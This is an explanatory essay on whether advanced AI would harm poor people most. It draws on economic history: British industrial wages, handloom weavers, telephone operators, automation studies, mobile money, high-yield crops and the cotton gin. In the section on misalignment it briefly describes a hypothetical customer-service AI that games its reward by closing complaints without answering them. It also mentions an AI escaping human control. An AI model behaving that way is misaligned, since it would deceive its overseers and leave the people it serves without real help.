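# Would Advanced AI Harm the Underprivileged Most, as Earlier Technologies Did?

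## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as translating a text, screening job applications or writing computer code. Many AI developers and researchers expect it to change economies as thoroughly as steam power and electricity did, but they disagree about who would be harmed. One view is that people with little money, legal protection or political voice would be harmed most, because earlier technologies harmed them most and AI already does. Critics reply that the worst AI disasters would strike rich and poor together, or that AI threatens well-paid office work first. Others think poor people have the most to gain, because AI could make expert advice cheap and they are least able to afford it now.

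The argument appeared in an online discussion in August 2022 about why so few people outside the participants' own circle worried about AI. One suggestion was that people worry about threats to themselves, and that the harms of AI fall on groups with few members in science and technology and few means of raising the alarm. A commenter defended this by saying that every transformative technology the commenter could think of (one that changes how a whole economy or society works) had affected people more "the lower down the social strata you go". The commenter wrote that AI had already made the pattern worse, and saw no reason why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, would break it. In the commenter's view, even an AGI with slightly wrong goals would enlarge the harms that AI does now.

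The replies argued that an AGI with the wrong goals would endanger everyone, much as a full nuclear war would, and that privilege would be little protection. They also argued that once AI could do varied work as well as people can, a computer programmer would be just as unemployed as a coal miner. The claim's defender had already allowed that the pattern might not hold for existential risk, which covers human extinction and collapses from which humanity would never recover. The claim therefore covers all lesser harms, including lost jobs, wrongful decisions by officials who rely on software, and disasters that people survive.

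The comparison with earlier technologies has a much larger audience than that discussion. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) to AI. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter responding to the Industrial Revolution, according to the Vatican press office notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Religion News Service reported in *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* that the new letter presents AI as another industrial revolution. Leo wrote that AI "tends to amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources". He also warned of communities without access to basic technology, opaque algorithms that perpetuate discrimination, and "new forms of slavery" in the extraction of minerals for AI hardware.

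Leo's position is close to the forum commenter's but easier to defend, because he describes a tendency. He asks for taxes that ease the burden on the most vulnerable, stricter rules for AI companies and wider sharing of the benefits, which would be pointless if the poor were bound to lose. Strictly speaking, his sentence about power concerns people at the top. The rich can gain power without the poor losing income, although losing influence over one's employer or government is also a harm.

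### Three steps

The argument is that earlier technologies harmed the underprivileged most, that present AI does the same, and that powerful AI would too. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others are true.

As the commenter worded it, the historical step allows no exceptions, so one transformative technology that harmed the rich more than the poor would refute it. It would be easier to defend if it were limited to most such technologies, or to their first few decades. The weaker claim would still matter, because a grandchild's higher wages don't compensate a weaver who loses a trade at forty. The verb "affect" is also ambiguous. If a technology raises every income but raises high incomes faster, poor people are better off than they would have been without it, but further behind their neighbours. People would disagree about whether that is harm. It can become harm, for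 instance when richer buyers push up housing prices in a city where the poor also have to live.

Establishing the step about present AI requires comparing its harms to poor and better-off people, not just listing victims. Participants in the 2022 discussion mentioned discriminatory algorithms in criminal sentencing. Defendants suffer if a court relies on one, but this example is little evidence of how the harms of AI as a whole divide between rich and poor. The software also has to be compared with the judges, clerks and recruiters whose judgement it replaced, since they had prejudices of their own. The commenter went further and claimed that AI has greatly worsened the old pattern. For that to be true, the gap in harm between poor and rich would have to be wider for AI than it was for earlier technologies, and the discussion offered no figures for this comparison.

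The commenter extrapolated the trend to powerful AI because nothing seemed likely to interrupt it. That is weak support, since a trend continues if its causes do, and more capable AI could weaken some causes while strengthening others. Better systems may make fewer mistakes about poor people, which would help if those mistakes are why they suffer today. But if they suffer because other people own the machines and write the rules, more capable machines leave that cause in place and may well strengthen it. The conclusion could be true even if the claim about history is false, because an economy in which machines did all the work might be very hard on people who own nothing.

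The steps in this argument are hard to connect because researchers who study AI's present harms often work apart from those who study its future ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition of the series, which governments started after a summit in 2023, had also dealt with bias and privacy. The new edition leaves those subjects to other bodies, though it keeps a chapter on labour markets. There are decent reasons for this division, but a reader who wants to know whether today's unequal harms will grow as AI becomes more capable has to combine research on both.

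### AGI and misalignment

People who accept the rough meaning of AGI still disagree about whether it exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought that AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. One candidate is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal without verbal instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which ran the evaluation, cautions against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

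Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he said it could still be five to ten years away. In April he named memory and the ability to keep learning from experience among the missing pieces.

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. The term mixes up breadth and level of ability, as Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts them as AGI because their range was so wide. Joscha Bach, who took up the idea of AGI early, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text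 than today's models need.

Who gets hurt depends more on an AI's particular abilities than on whether it is called general. An employer can dismiss bookkeepers once software keeps books well and cheaply. To escape human control, an AI would need other skills, such as planning over long periods and breaking into computers. Mass unemployment and an AI takeover could therefore come at different times and from different systems, and evidence about one does not settle whether the other will happen.

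Alignment is the match between the goals an AI pursues and the goals people want it to pursue. Misalignment can arise without malice or a programming error, because developers do not write out a modern system's goals. They train the system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and it may learn a goal that is only close to the intended one. For example, a customer-service system rewarded for closing complaints may learn to close them without answering them. A slightly misaligned AI has goals that are right in most respects and wrong in a few, and the 2022 commenter thought that even this would be enough to increase the present harms.

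The phrase "the goals that people want" doesn't specify which people. An AI may do exactly what its owner asks while harming somebody else. For example, a landlord's software that finds the highest rent each tenant will pay is working as the landlord intended. Some writers would call this system misaligned because it acts against the wishes of the people it affects, while others would call it aligned with a greedy landlord. Technical work that makes AI obey its owner would help with the complaints that nobody answered, but not with the tenants' rents. If most harm to the underprivileged comes from obedient systems, the claim about powerful AI does not depend on misalignment.

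### Exposure and vulnerability

A harm can fall more heavily on the poor because they are more exposed to it, more vulnerable to it, or both. Exposure is how likely a person is to encounter the harm. Vulnerability is how much the person loses from it and how hard it is to recover or get redress. Two families on the same flood plain are equally exposed, but the one without insurance or a relative with a spare room is more vulnerable.

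In the 2022 discussion, a participant who suggested that AI harms the underprivileged contrasted it with natural disasters, saying that disasters affect everyone more or less equally. Another participant objected that climate change and pandemics also hit the poor harder, and the evidence on disasters favours the objection. Announcing a study of 117 countries, the World Bank (2016) reported that the damage to well-being exceeded the damage to property in all of them, in part because poor people have a limited ability to cope with losses. So a disaster can harm poor people more even when it strikes rich and poor alike.

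The same reasoning weakens the reply about the programmer and the coal miner. If AGI put both out of work, their exposure would be equal, but a programmer with savings and a paid-off house could live for some years without wages, while a miner with debts might run out of money within a month. (Occupation is only a rough guide, since a programmer may have a large mortgage and a miner a good union pension.) Showing that the harm would be equal requires showing that savings, property and political influence would stop being useful. That would be true if humans went extinct, but during a long period of unemployment these would be among the most useful things a person could have.

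Exposure to AI is harder to judge than exposure to floods. Early in 2026, over half the population used AI in some countries, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that the rate was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Someone who never opens a chatbot gets neither good nor bad medical advice from one, but a bank or welfare office may still use AI to process that person's application. Usage figures therefore miss the people on whom others use AI, often without giving them a choice.

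### When is a harm disproportionate?

Suppose a household with a yearly income of $10,000 loses $1,000, and one with a yearly income of $200,000 loses $5,000. The rich household loses five times as much money, but the poor household loses four times as large a share of its income (10% versus 2.5%).

A third measure, the share of victims who are poor, depends on the size of each group. If a town has 20 such poor households and 80 such rich ones, and the same misfortune strikes half of each group, 10 of the 50 victims are poor. Each of the three measures gives a different result.

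| Measure | Poor households | Rich households | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss per victim | $1,000 | $5,000 | Rich |
| Loss relative to yearly income | 10% | 2.5% | Poor |
| Share of victims (share of town) | 20% (20%) | 80% (80%) | Neither |

If the misfortune instead strikes all 20 poor households and, as before, 40 rich ones, the poor make up a third of the victims but only a fifth of the town. The loss per household is the same, but the poor are now more exposed. Of the three measures, only the share of victims reflects this change. Loss relative to means captures part of a household's vulnerability, because income doesn't reliably indicate its savings or its chance of winning an appeal.

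Absolute loss is the weakest guide to who suffers. Rich people have more to lose, so almost any damage to property or pay seems to fall mainly on them when measured in dollars. Economists often correct for this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes equal percentage losses equally bad. Losing $1,000 would then hurt a household earning $10,000 as much as losing $20,000 would hurt one earning $200,000. Even this assumption may understate the harm to people near subsistence, for whom the last tenth of income may pay for food or medicine.

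The choice of measure can change a policy. *Unbreakable* (2016), the study behind the World Bank's announcement, put asset losses from natural disasters in the 117 countries at an average of $327 billion a year. The loss of well-being was equivalent to a fall in consumption of about $520 billion, some 60% more. Poverty explains only part of the gap. It also arises because disasters concentrate their damage on a few people, and others share only part of their losses. But the gap is large enough to change where flood defences should be built. According to the account of the study in Rappler's *Natural disasters push 26M into poverty annually*, dikes and drains in a poorer district would save less property but more well-being than the same works elsewhere.

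A harm from AI is best called disproportionate if a group loses more than its share of the population would predict, and also more than its means of bearing loss would predict. By that standard, mass dismissals of well-paid lawyers could cost billions without being disproportionate, if the lawyers had the savings to get through them. Wrongly stopped welfare payments could easily qualify, even if the sum were much smaller. Extinction would take everything from everyone, so it would not be disproportionate harm to the poor by either test.

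## Did earlier technologies cost poor workers the most?

Economists who study how machines affect workers usually begin with Britain, where spinning machines, steam engines and factories spread from the 1760s. Friedrich Engels, who described the factory towns in 1845, wrote that industrialists grew rich on the misery of wage earners. Testing his claim requires knowing how much the average worker produced and how much that worker's pay could buy, and economic historians still disagree about both.

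### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Allen (2009) reported in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for price changes) rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

Allen argues that profits rose because new machinery made capital more valuable and the country had too little of it. The rate of profit rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth, and profits took a growing share of national income. In Allen's model, property owners do the saving, so higher profits increased saving and investment. By mid-century, investment had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output. On this account, the unequal decades were part of the growth process because high profits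 paid for the capital that later raised wages. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suggests that these were incidental because his model fits the data without them, but that doesn't rule them out.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's estimates of earnings and compared them with newer estimates of output. Crafts calculated that, even by the older method, the 46% should have been 39%. By the newer estimates, output per worker rose 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, while real earnings rose 11.6%. This small gap widened in the 1820s and 1830s but had nearly closed by 1850.

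| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work, as opposed to profits and rents. Allen estimates that it fell by more than eleven percentage points between 1800 and 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly. They disagree mainly because they adjust wages by different prices. A family's living standard depends on the price of what it buys, such as bread and housing, whereas the labour share depends on the price of what the economy produces. In Britain, that output included a great deal of cotton cloth for export,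 which was becoming much cheaper. Between 1800 and 1830, average earnings rose by less than 5% relative to the cost of living, but by about 19% relative to the price of British output. Workers could therefore keep their share of national income and still see little improvement in their living standards.

Allen had no good series for the price of output in 2009, so he used the cost of living for both purposes. He checked the result against an older set of national accounts in current prices, which also showed the labour share falling, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Crafts points to Allen's own later estimates, based on contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes, which put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. These estimates make a large fall hard to defend. On Crafts's figures, profits grew from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while land rents shrank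 from 21.8% to 8.5%, so capitalists gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

Historians largely agree on what British workers earned in money, but they disagree about the cost of living. As Acemoglu and Johnson explain in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), estimates of the rise in real wages between 1815 and 1851 are 21% (Charles Feinstein), 25% (Allen) and 51% (Gregory Clark). Much of the difference comes from the price of bread, since bread and flour took up roughly 30% of a working family's budget. Clark inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of the loaf had changed. In his index, the cost of living fell quickly after 1820, so the same wage bought more. Allen used recorded shop prices for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and recorded bread prices do seem better evidence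 than prices inferred from wheat.

Crafts cites Clark's estimate that real earnings rose by 46.5% from 1780 to 1840, and an estimate of 35.0% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who also used a different series of money wages. Output per worker rose by about 38% in those years. If Clark is right, real earnings grew faster than output per worker and there was no pause to explain. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher series.

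Even the lowest estimate shows a small rise, so the averages don't support the view that machinery made British workers as a whole poorer. They might have done worse without machinery. Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as before, and Crafts estimates that such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Steam power can't have caused much of the slow progress either, because few firms used it yet. It added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

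An average can rise slowly while some of the people in it are ruined, though, and Crafts says plainly that mechanisation devastated some workers.

### The handloom weavers

The best-known victims were the people who wove cotton cloth by hand, mostly at home. Machinery first made them prosperous. In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795, with power-assisted spinning machines, it took 300. Somebody had to weave all this cheap yarn, and no practical machine could yet do it. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands took it up, including many spinners who had lost their old work. A handloom weaver's average weekly wage rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, according to figures that Crafts quotes. (There were 240 old pence to the pound.)

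In the annual series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, weavers' wages then collapsed from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers' wages stayed at a little over 120. By 1830 weavers earned 75 pence. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours. Accounts of the good years describe a four-day week, while accounts of the 1830s describe six days of fourteen to sixteen hours. The number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850.

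The power loom, a weaving machine that factories drove by water or steam, eventually ended handloom weaving, but it probably didn't start the trade's decline. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, by which time weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 at handlooms. Handloom weaving was easy to enter, and the number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, which would have pushed down the rate for a piece of cloth even without a new machine. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the decline to the power loom, whose numbers were growing fast in these years. The power loom's effect is much easier to see after 1820.

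The weavers' case fits poorly with the idea that technology hurts poorer people more. In 1806 they earned twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned about a fifth less. The factories replaced experienced men with women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. So fairly well-paid people lost work to the power loom, and some of that work went to poorer people on harsh terms.

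Once their pay fell, however, the weavers had few ways to protect themselves. Lancashire had no other booming industry that could absorb them, and some weavers did not want to give up their independence for factory discipline. Weavers petitioned Parliament for help, but few of them had any part in choosing it, since fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. The law also forbade workers to bargain together.

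Farm labourers better fit the claim that earlier technologies hurt poor workers the most. In the 1820s they earned about half as much a day as skilled builders. Many of them threshed grain by hand in winter, and threshing machines took that income away. Crafts notes that the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32 were partly a response to those machines.

Wage statistics also leave out the enslaved people who grew the cotton, because they received no wages. British mills could expand so fast because the American South supplied them. The United States cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, with the help of the cotton gin, a machine that separates the fibre from the seeds. Acemoglu and Johnson complain that several economic historians describe this growth without mentioning that slavery became more intense, or that owners forced enslaved people to move across the Deep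 South. This is perhaps the clearest case of new machinery harming the people with the fewest rights, and the harm came from making forced labour more profitable rather than from replacing workers.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, probably changed his mind about machinery because of what happened to the weavers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". The history of spinning supported this, since displaced spinners had found work in weaving. But in 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, saying that his opinions had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need workers.

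Acemoglu and Johnson don't claim to know exactly what persuaded Ricardo, but they think events are a more likely cause than books, because he had rejected a similar argument from another economist, John Barton, in 1817. He had since joined Parliament and sat on a committee that heard that many workers could not live on their wages, while angry weavers were petitioning and demonstrating. Other historians give the new chapter a milder reading, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and, eventually, to more demand for workers. That would bring him close to Allen's account of how the pause ended.

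Modern economics can explain Ricardo's worry. Employers base pay on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. A machine can lower this amount while raising output per worker. For example, a mill full of power looms makes far more cloth per person than a village of weavers, but its owner gains little from hiring another weaver with a handloom. Wages recover if the growing industry needs people for jobs that machines can't do, or if new kinds of work appear elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson think such work was scarce until the railway age began in the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850, too late for most people who had learned to weave in the good years.

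### The United States in the twentieth century

Twentieth-century records cover many more occupations. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each US census occupation, to see which jobs new inventions could take over. Through the century, technology shifted demand towards occupations with higher pay and more educated workers. The share of employment in occupations with less educated workers fell in every period the researchers examined.

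Machines replaced manual work throughout. Inventions related to mental work were good for employment at first, and began to reduce it only after the 1960s, as computers spread. Such inventions also became more common: NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a summary of this research from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives their share of patents as about 8% in 1850 and 36% in 2010. (Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse the old pattern and favour lower-paid occupations.)

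This is good evidence that technology often worked against people in low-paid jobs, but it tracks occupations rather than the people in them. If farm labourers' children become typists, the number of farm labourers falls even though their families may be better off. After 1980, the occupations most exposed to new technology were in the middle of the pay scale, not at the bottom. Economists call the result job polarisation, because employment grows at both ends of the scale while the middle shrinks. Liu and colleagues found signs of it much earlier in the century.

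In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how far each group had specialised in routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. Relative wage losses among the groups that specialised in this work accounted for between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over about four decades. A group's relative wage can fall just because other people's pay rose faster, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that the real wages of less educated Americans have fallen significantly since 1980, so some of these workers also became poorer in absolute terms.

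When researchers compare large groups over decades, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one machine, or to separate workers who already had the job from those who would have taken it later. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, avoided both problems by studying one machine and one job.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, in exchanges serving over half the national network. Cities switched in different years, and smaller cities usually switched all at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had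 switched with cities that had not.

After a city made the switch, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of all employment among young, white, American-born women. Women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. They became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or took somewhat worse-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages in these cities settled at a significantly lower level. Many of the secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers once they became available.

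The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using family-history records to follow women who had changed their names on marriage. They compared each operator with women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Older operators were especially likely to have left work.

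A government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, gives some idea of the first year. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, 33 had found work in other industries, and the other 27, more than a third, had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

The recovery among younger women was weaker in manufacturing cities, which offered fewer of the jobs young women usually got, and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand. The same technology could therefore do more harm in a poor local economy than in a healthy one.

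Operators were not the poorest American women. Almost all were white and born in the United States. Black and immigrant women were already worse off, and because employers rarely hired them as operators, few had jobs to lose to this technology. A study of displaced workers can miss people whom employers never hired.

### Losses at the top and the bottom

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) followed individual Americans across many occupations. It matched patents to the tasks in each job and linked the results to social security earnings records from 1981 to 2016. The researchers have changed their conclusions since an earlier version, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2021), which reported losses at both the bottom and the top of the earnings distribution. It attributed these losses to machines taking over the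 tasks of low-paid workers and to the skills of the best-paid becoming obsolete.

The November 2025 revision separates two kinds of technology. Labour-saving technology takes over routine tasks, as an automated payment system does for a car-park attendant. Labour-augmenting technology helps with the less routine parts of a job, as software for estimating building costs does for an architect. When exposure to labour-saving technology rose from the median to the 90th percentile, workers' earnings over the next five years fell by 2.2% to 2.9%. For someone earning $50,000, roughly the median in the sample, that is between $1,100 and $1,450 a year. These figures are averages, and more than half of the average effect came from an increased risk of losing a job and ending up with much lower earnings.

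Losses from labour-saving technology had no clear relation to workers' age, education or pay relative to colleagues, so the extra loss among the lowest-paid that the 2021 version reported no longer appears. The losses among the highest-paid remain, but they come from labour-augmenting technology. That technology raised employment and benefited newcomers, but it reduced the earnings of established workers, especially older and better-paid ones, because people who have spent decades mastering a method have more to lose when it changes. Earnings fell by 4.6% for workers in the top 5% of the pay range within their occupation and industry, while those in the lower half lost essentially nothing.

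"Better-paid" in these results means better-paid than others in the same occupation and industry. The top group includes the best-paid clerks as well as the best-paid surgeons, so the results don't show that rich Americans lost more than poor ones. Across occupations, exposure to labour-saving technology was highest in the middle of the pay scale. If exposed workers lose about the same percentage at every pay level, the middle probably bore the largest direct losses.

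Low-paid people may still have suffered in ways this method would miss. The sample covers people aged 25 to 55 with steady work histories, which excludes many people with the least secure jobs. Displaced clerks may also compete for jobs in shops and restaurants and hold down wages there. And equal percentage losses can do more harm to people near subsistence.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation widened wage inequality is compatible with Kogan and colleagues' finding of no pattern by education, because the studies make different comparisons. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at whole groups over decades, so their results include a general decline in demand for less educated workers. Kogan and colleagues compared similar workers and controlled for trends in each industry and occupation, which removes much of that decline. A machine could reduce exposed workers' pay by the same percentage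 whatever their education, even though more machines arrive over time in the work that less educated people do.

The direct losses are also only part of a technology's effect, because other workers in an innovating industry, whose tasks the machines didn't affect, earned more as productivity rose.

### Always, often, or for a generation?

Transformative technologies have not always done the most harm to the work and wages of the worst-off. Spinning machines more than tripled weavers' weekly pay in 35 years. The weavers who later lost their trade had started from a position well above that of factory workers. In recent decades, labour-augmenting technology reduced the earnings of experienced, well-paid workers but barely changed those of their lower-paid colleagues.

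It is defensible to say that earlier technologies often harmed poor workers the most, particularly in the United States, where a century of technology shifted demand away from less educated and lower-paid occupations. Threshing machines and the cotton gin are further examples. But in Britain labour's share of income probably held steady, and in the United States after 1980 workers in the middle were more exposed than those at the bottom. A fair count would also have to include technologies that raised poor people's incomes or improved their health.

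The claim is best supported for displaced workers. Handloom weavers, telephone operators and Americans exposed to labour-saving technology since the 1980s all lost income, even where the wider economy adjusted. The weavers' losses lasted about a generation. The American studies follow people for five or ten years, so they show that many didn't recover quickly but can't establish whether the losses were lifelong.

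Displaced workers are not always already poor, although displacement can make them poor. The history of wages is therefore evidence that people whose work AI takes over will lose out, and that those without savings or other job prospects will suffer most. It is much weaker evidence that AI will take over the work of the poor first.

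## Which technologies helped the poor most, and what made the difference?

Wage records leave out much of how technology affects poor people. A vaccine, for example, can save a child without changing the parents' pay. Research on health, food, money and forced labour has found both larger gains and worse harms for the poor than wage records suggest.

### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, which started in Kenya in March 2007, lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. They deposit and withdraw cash through local agents. By the mid-2010s, Kenya had 110,000 of these agents but only about 2,700 cash machines, and 96% of households included at least one user.

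People who choose to use mobile money may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would prove little. Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, instead compared households that gained many agents within a kilometre of home between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few. Food consumption in 2007 was unrelated to where agents later appeared, which suggests that the agents had not simply gone to places that were already doing better.

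The largest gains went to households headed by women. In 2014, those that had gained six nearby M-PESA agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that had gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty (living on less than $1.25 a day) was 9.2 percentage points lower. Across the sample, 43.3% of people were that poor. Suri and Jack estimate that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. They describe the 194,000 as 2% of Kenyan households, but they also put the number of households in Kenya at 5 million, so the share would be almost 4%.

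M-PESA helped mainly by making it cheap to move money. When a family's income fell or someone became ill, relatives and friends could send help quickly, and more of them did. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* stresses that this basic service, not loans or insurance, made the difference. Experiments with small loans to poor women in several countries had found very limited effects. In South Africa, where many people already had bank accounts, two large phone companies closed their mobile money services.

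The evidence has weaknesses. Outside Nairobi, 35% of households had dropped out of the survey by 2014, though the results on consumption and poverty held up in villages that lost fewer. More seriously, when Suri and Jack measured the change in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014, they found no average gain overall, only one among female-headed households. They end the paper by claiming that mobile phones merely correlate with economic development while "mobile money causes it". The blogger pgubb, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, praises the research but thinks this claim goes too far, and that seems right. The study is good evidence that M-PESA helped many poor women, but weaker evidence that it helped other people.

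### High-yield crops

The Green Revolution was an effort, mainly from the 1960s onwards, to breed more productive food crops for developing countries, beginning with rice, wheat and maize. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimated its effects in 90 countries.

Breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different times, so the study could compare yields for crops that already had improved varieties with yields for crops that did not. It then combined these estimates with the mix of crops each country grew before the Green Revolution. A country that happened to grow a lot of wheat got a larger boost than one that grew cassava, regardless of how well it was governed.

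"Two Blades of Grass," a study of the Green Revolution, found that new crop varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. Birth rates fell as food became more plentiful, and the same delay would have added 223 million people to the population of these countries.

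Gollin and colleagues attribute the wide spread of the seeds partly to public research. International institutes developed the varieties with money from foundations and national aid agencies, and put them in the public domain. Farmers could save seed from each harvest to plant again, and many sold or gave it to their neighbours. The donors had mixed motives, since the United States feared rural revolutions in Asia and Latin America during the Cold War. But the crops they chose suited poor people better than those of earlier colonial programmes, which had concentrated on products for industry or for consumers in the ruling country, such as sugar.

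The poorest places did not gain the most. Sorghum and cassava were improved later and less than wheat and rice, and some regions got little from the early work. A ten-year delay would have cost $1,273 per person across all 90 countries, but only $392 in the countries that are now least developed. These figures are national averages, so they don't show whether landless labourers gained as much as landowners. Cheaper grain helps people who buy their food, especially those who spend much of their income on it, but farmers who sell grain and can't grow the new varieties lose income when its price falls.

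### The cotton gin and factory smoke

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. An enslaved person needed about ten hours to remove the seeds from a pound of cotton by hand. Two people with a gin could clean about fifty pounds in that time, according to DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*, so each did the work of 25 people.

The cotton gin saved so much labour that cleaning cotton became cheap, which made every extra field worth more to its owner. But people still had to plant and pick the cotton by hand. As the National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* explains, planters wanted much more land and many more enslaved people, whom they made to work on larger plantations under a harsher routine. The enslaved population grew from roughly 790,000 in 1790 to 4 million in 1860, according to the Freedom Center's *Westward Expansion*. Owners sold about a million people to the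 lower South, which destroyed many families.

The gin was only one cause of this. Spinning machines and steamboats also raised the demand for American cotton, and the enslaved population would have grown somewhat anyway, because children inherited their mothers' status. The National Constitution Center's *The cotton gin* mentions that some of the country's founders may have expected slavery to fade away, before the gin made cotton so profitable, but nobody can know whether it would have.

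Economic output is a misleading measure of progress in the case of cotton grown by enslaved people. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) count the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people as well as what they produced. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, an enslaved person produced about $60 a year for the owner, but after emancipation even $100 a year was generally too little to persuade people to do the same gang labour. Slavery therefore cost at least $40 more per person each year than it produced, which for 4 million people comes to about 4% of national output in 1860. That is the lowest estimate. The highest is 35%, and the range is wide because the suffering of enslaved people is hard to price. Cotton made up most of the South's exports, but growing it with slave labour left the country as a whole worse off.

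Similarly, when cotton growing expanded in nineteenth-century Egypt, landowners imported slaves from Sudan. In *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, Saleh (2024) attributes this to a shortage of local workers and to large landholders' exclusive right to coerce them. In both countries, higher demand for labour led to more coercion where the law allowed it.

Steam power also harmed people who never worked with it. In *East-Side Story* (2021), the economists Stephan Heblich, Alex Trew and Yanos Zylberberg mapped nearly 5,000 industrial chimneys in 70 English cities in 1880 and modelled where the wind carried their smoke. The wind blew mostly from the west, so eastern districts tended to be dirtier. Families who could afford cleaner air moved away and low rents drew poorer families in, so a smoky district could become poor even if factory owners had not chosen a poor area to build in.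 The researchers estimate that smoke explains up to 15% of the differences in deprivation between neighbourhoods of the same city in 1881. These differences have persisted even though the smoke is gone.

### Rich first, poor later

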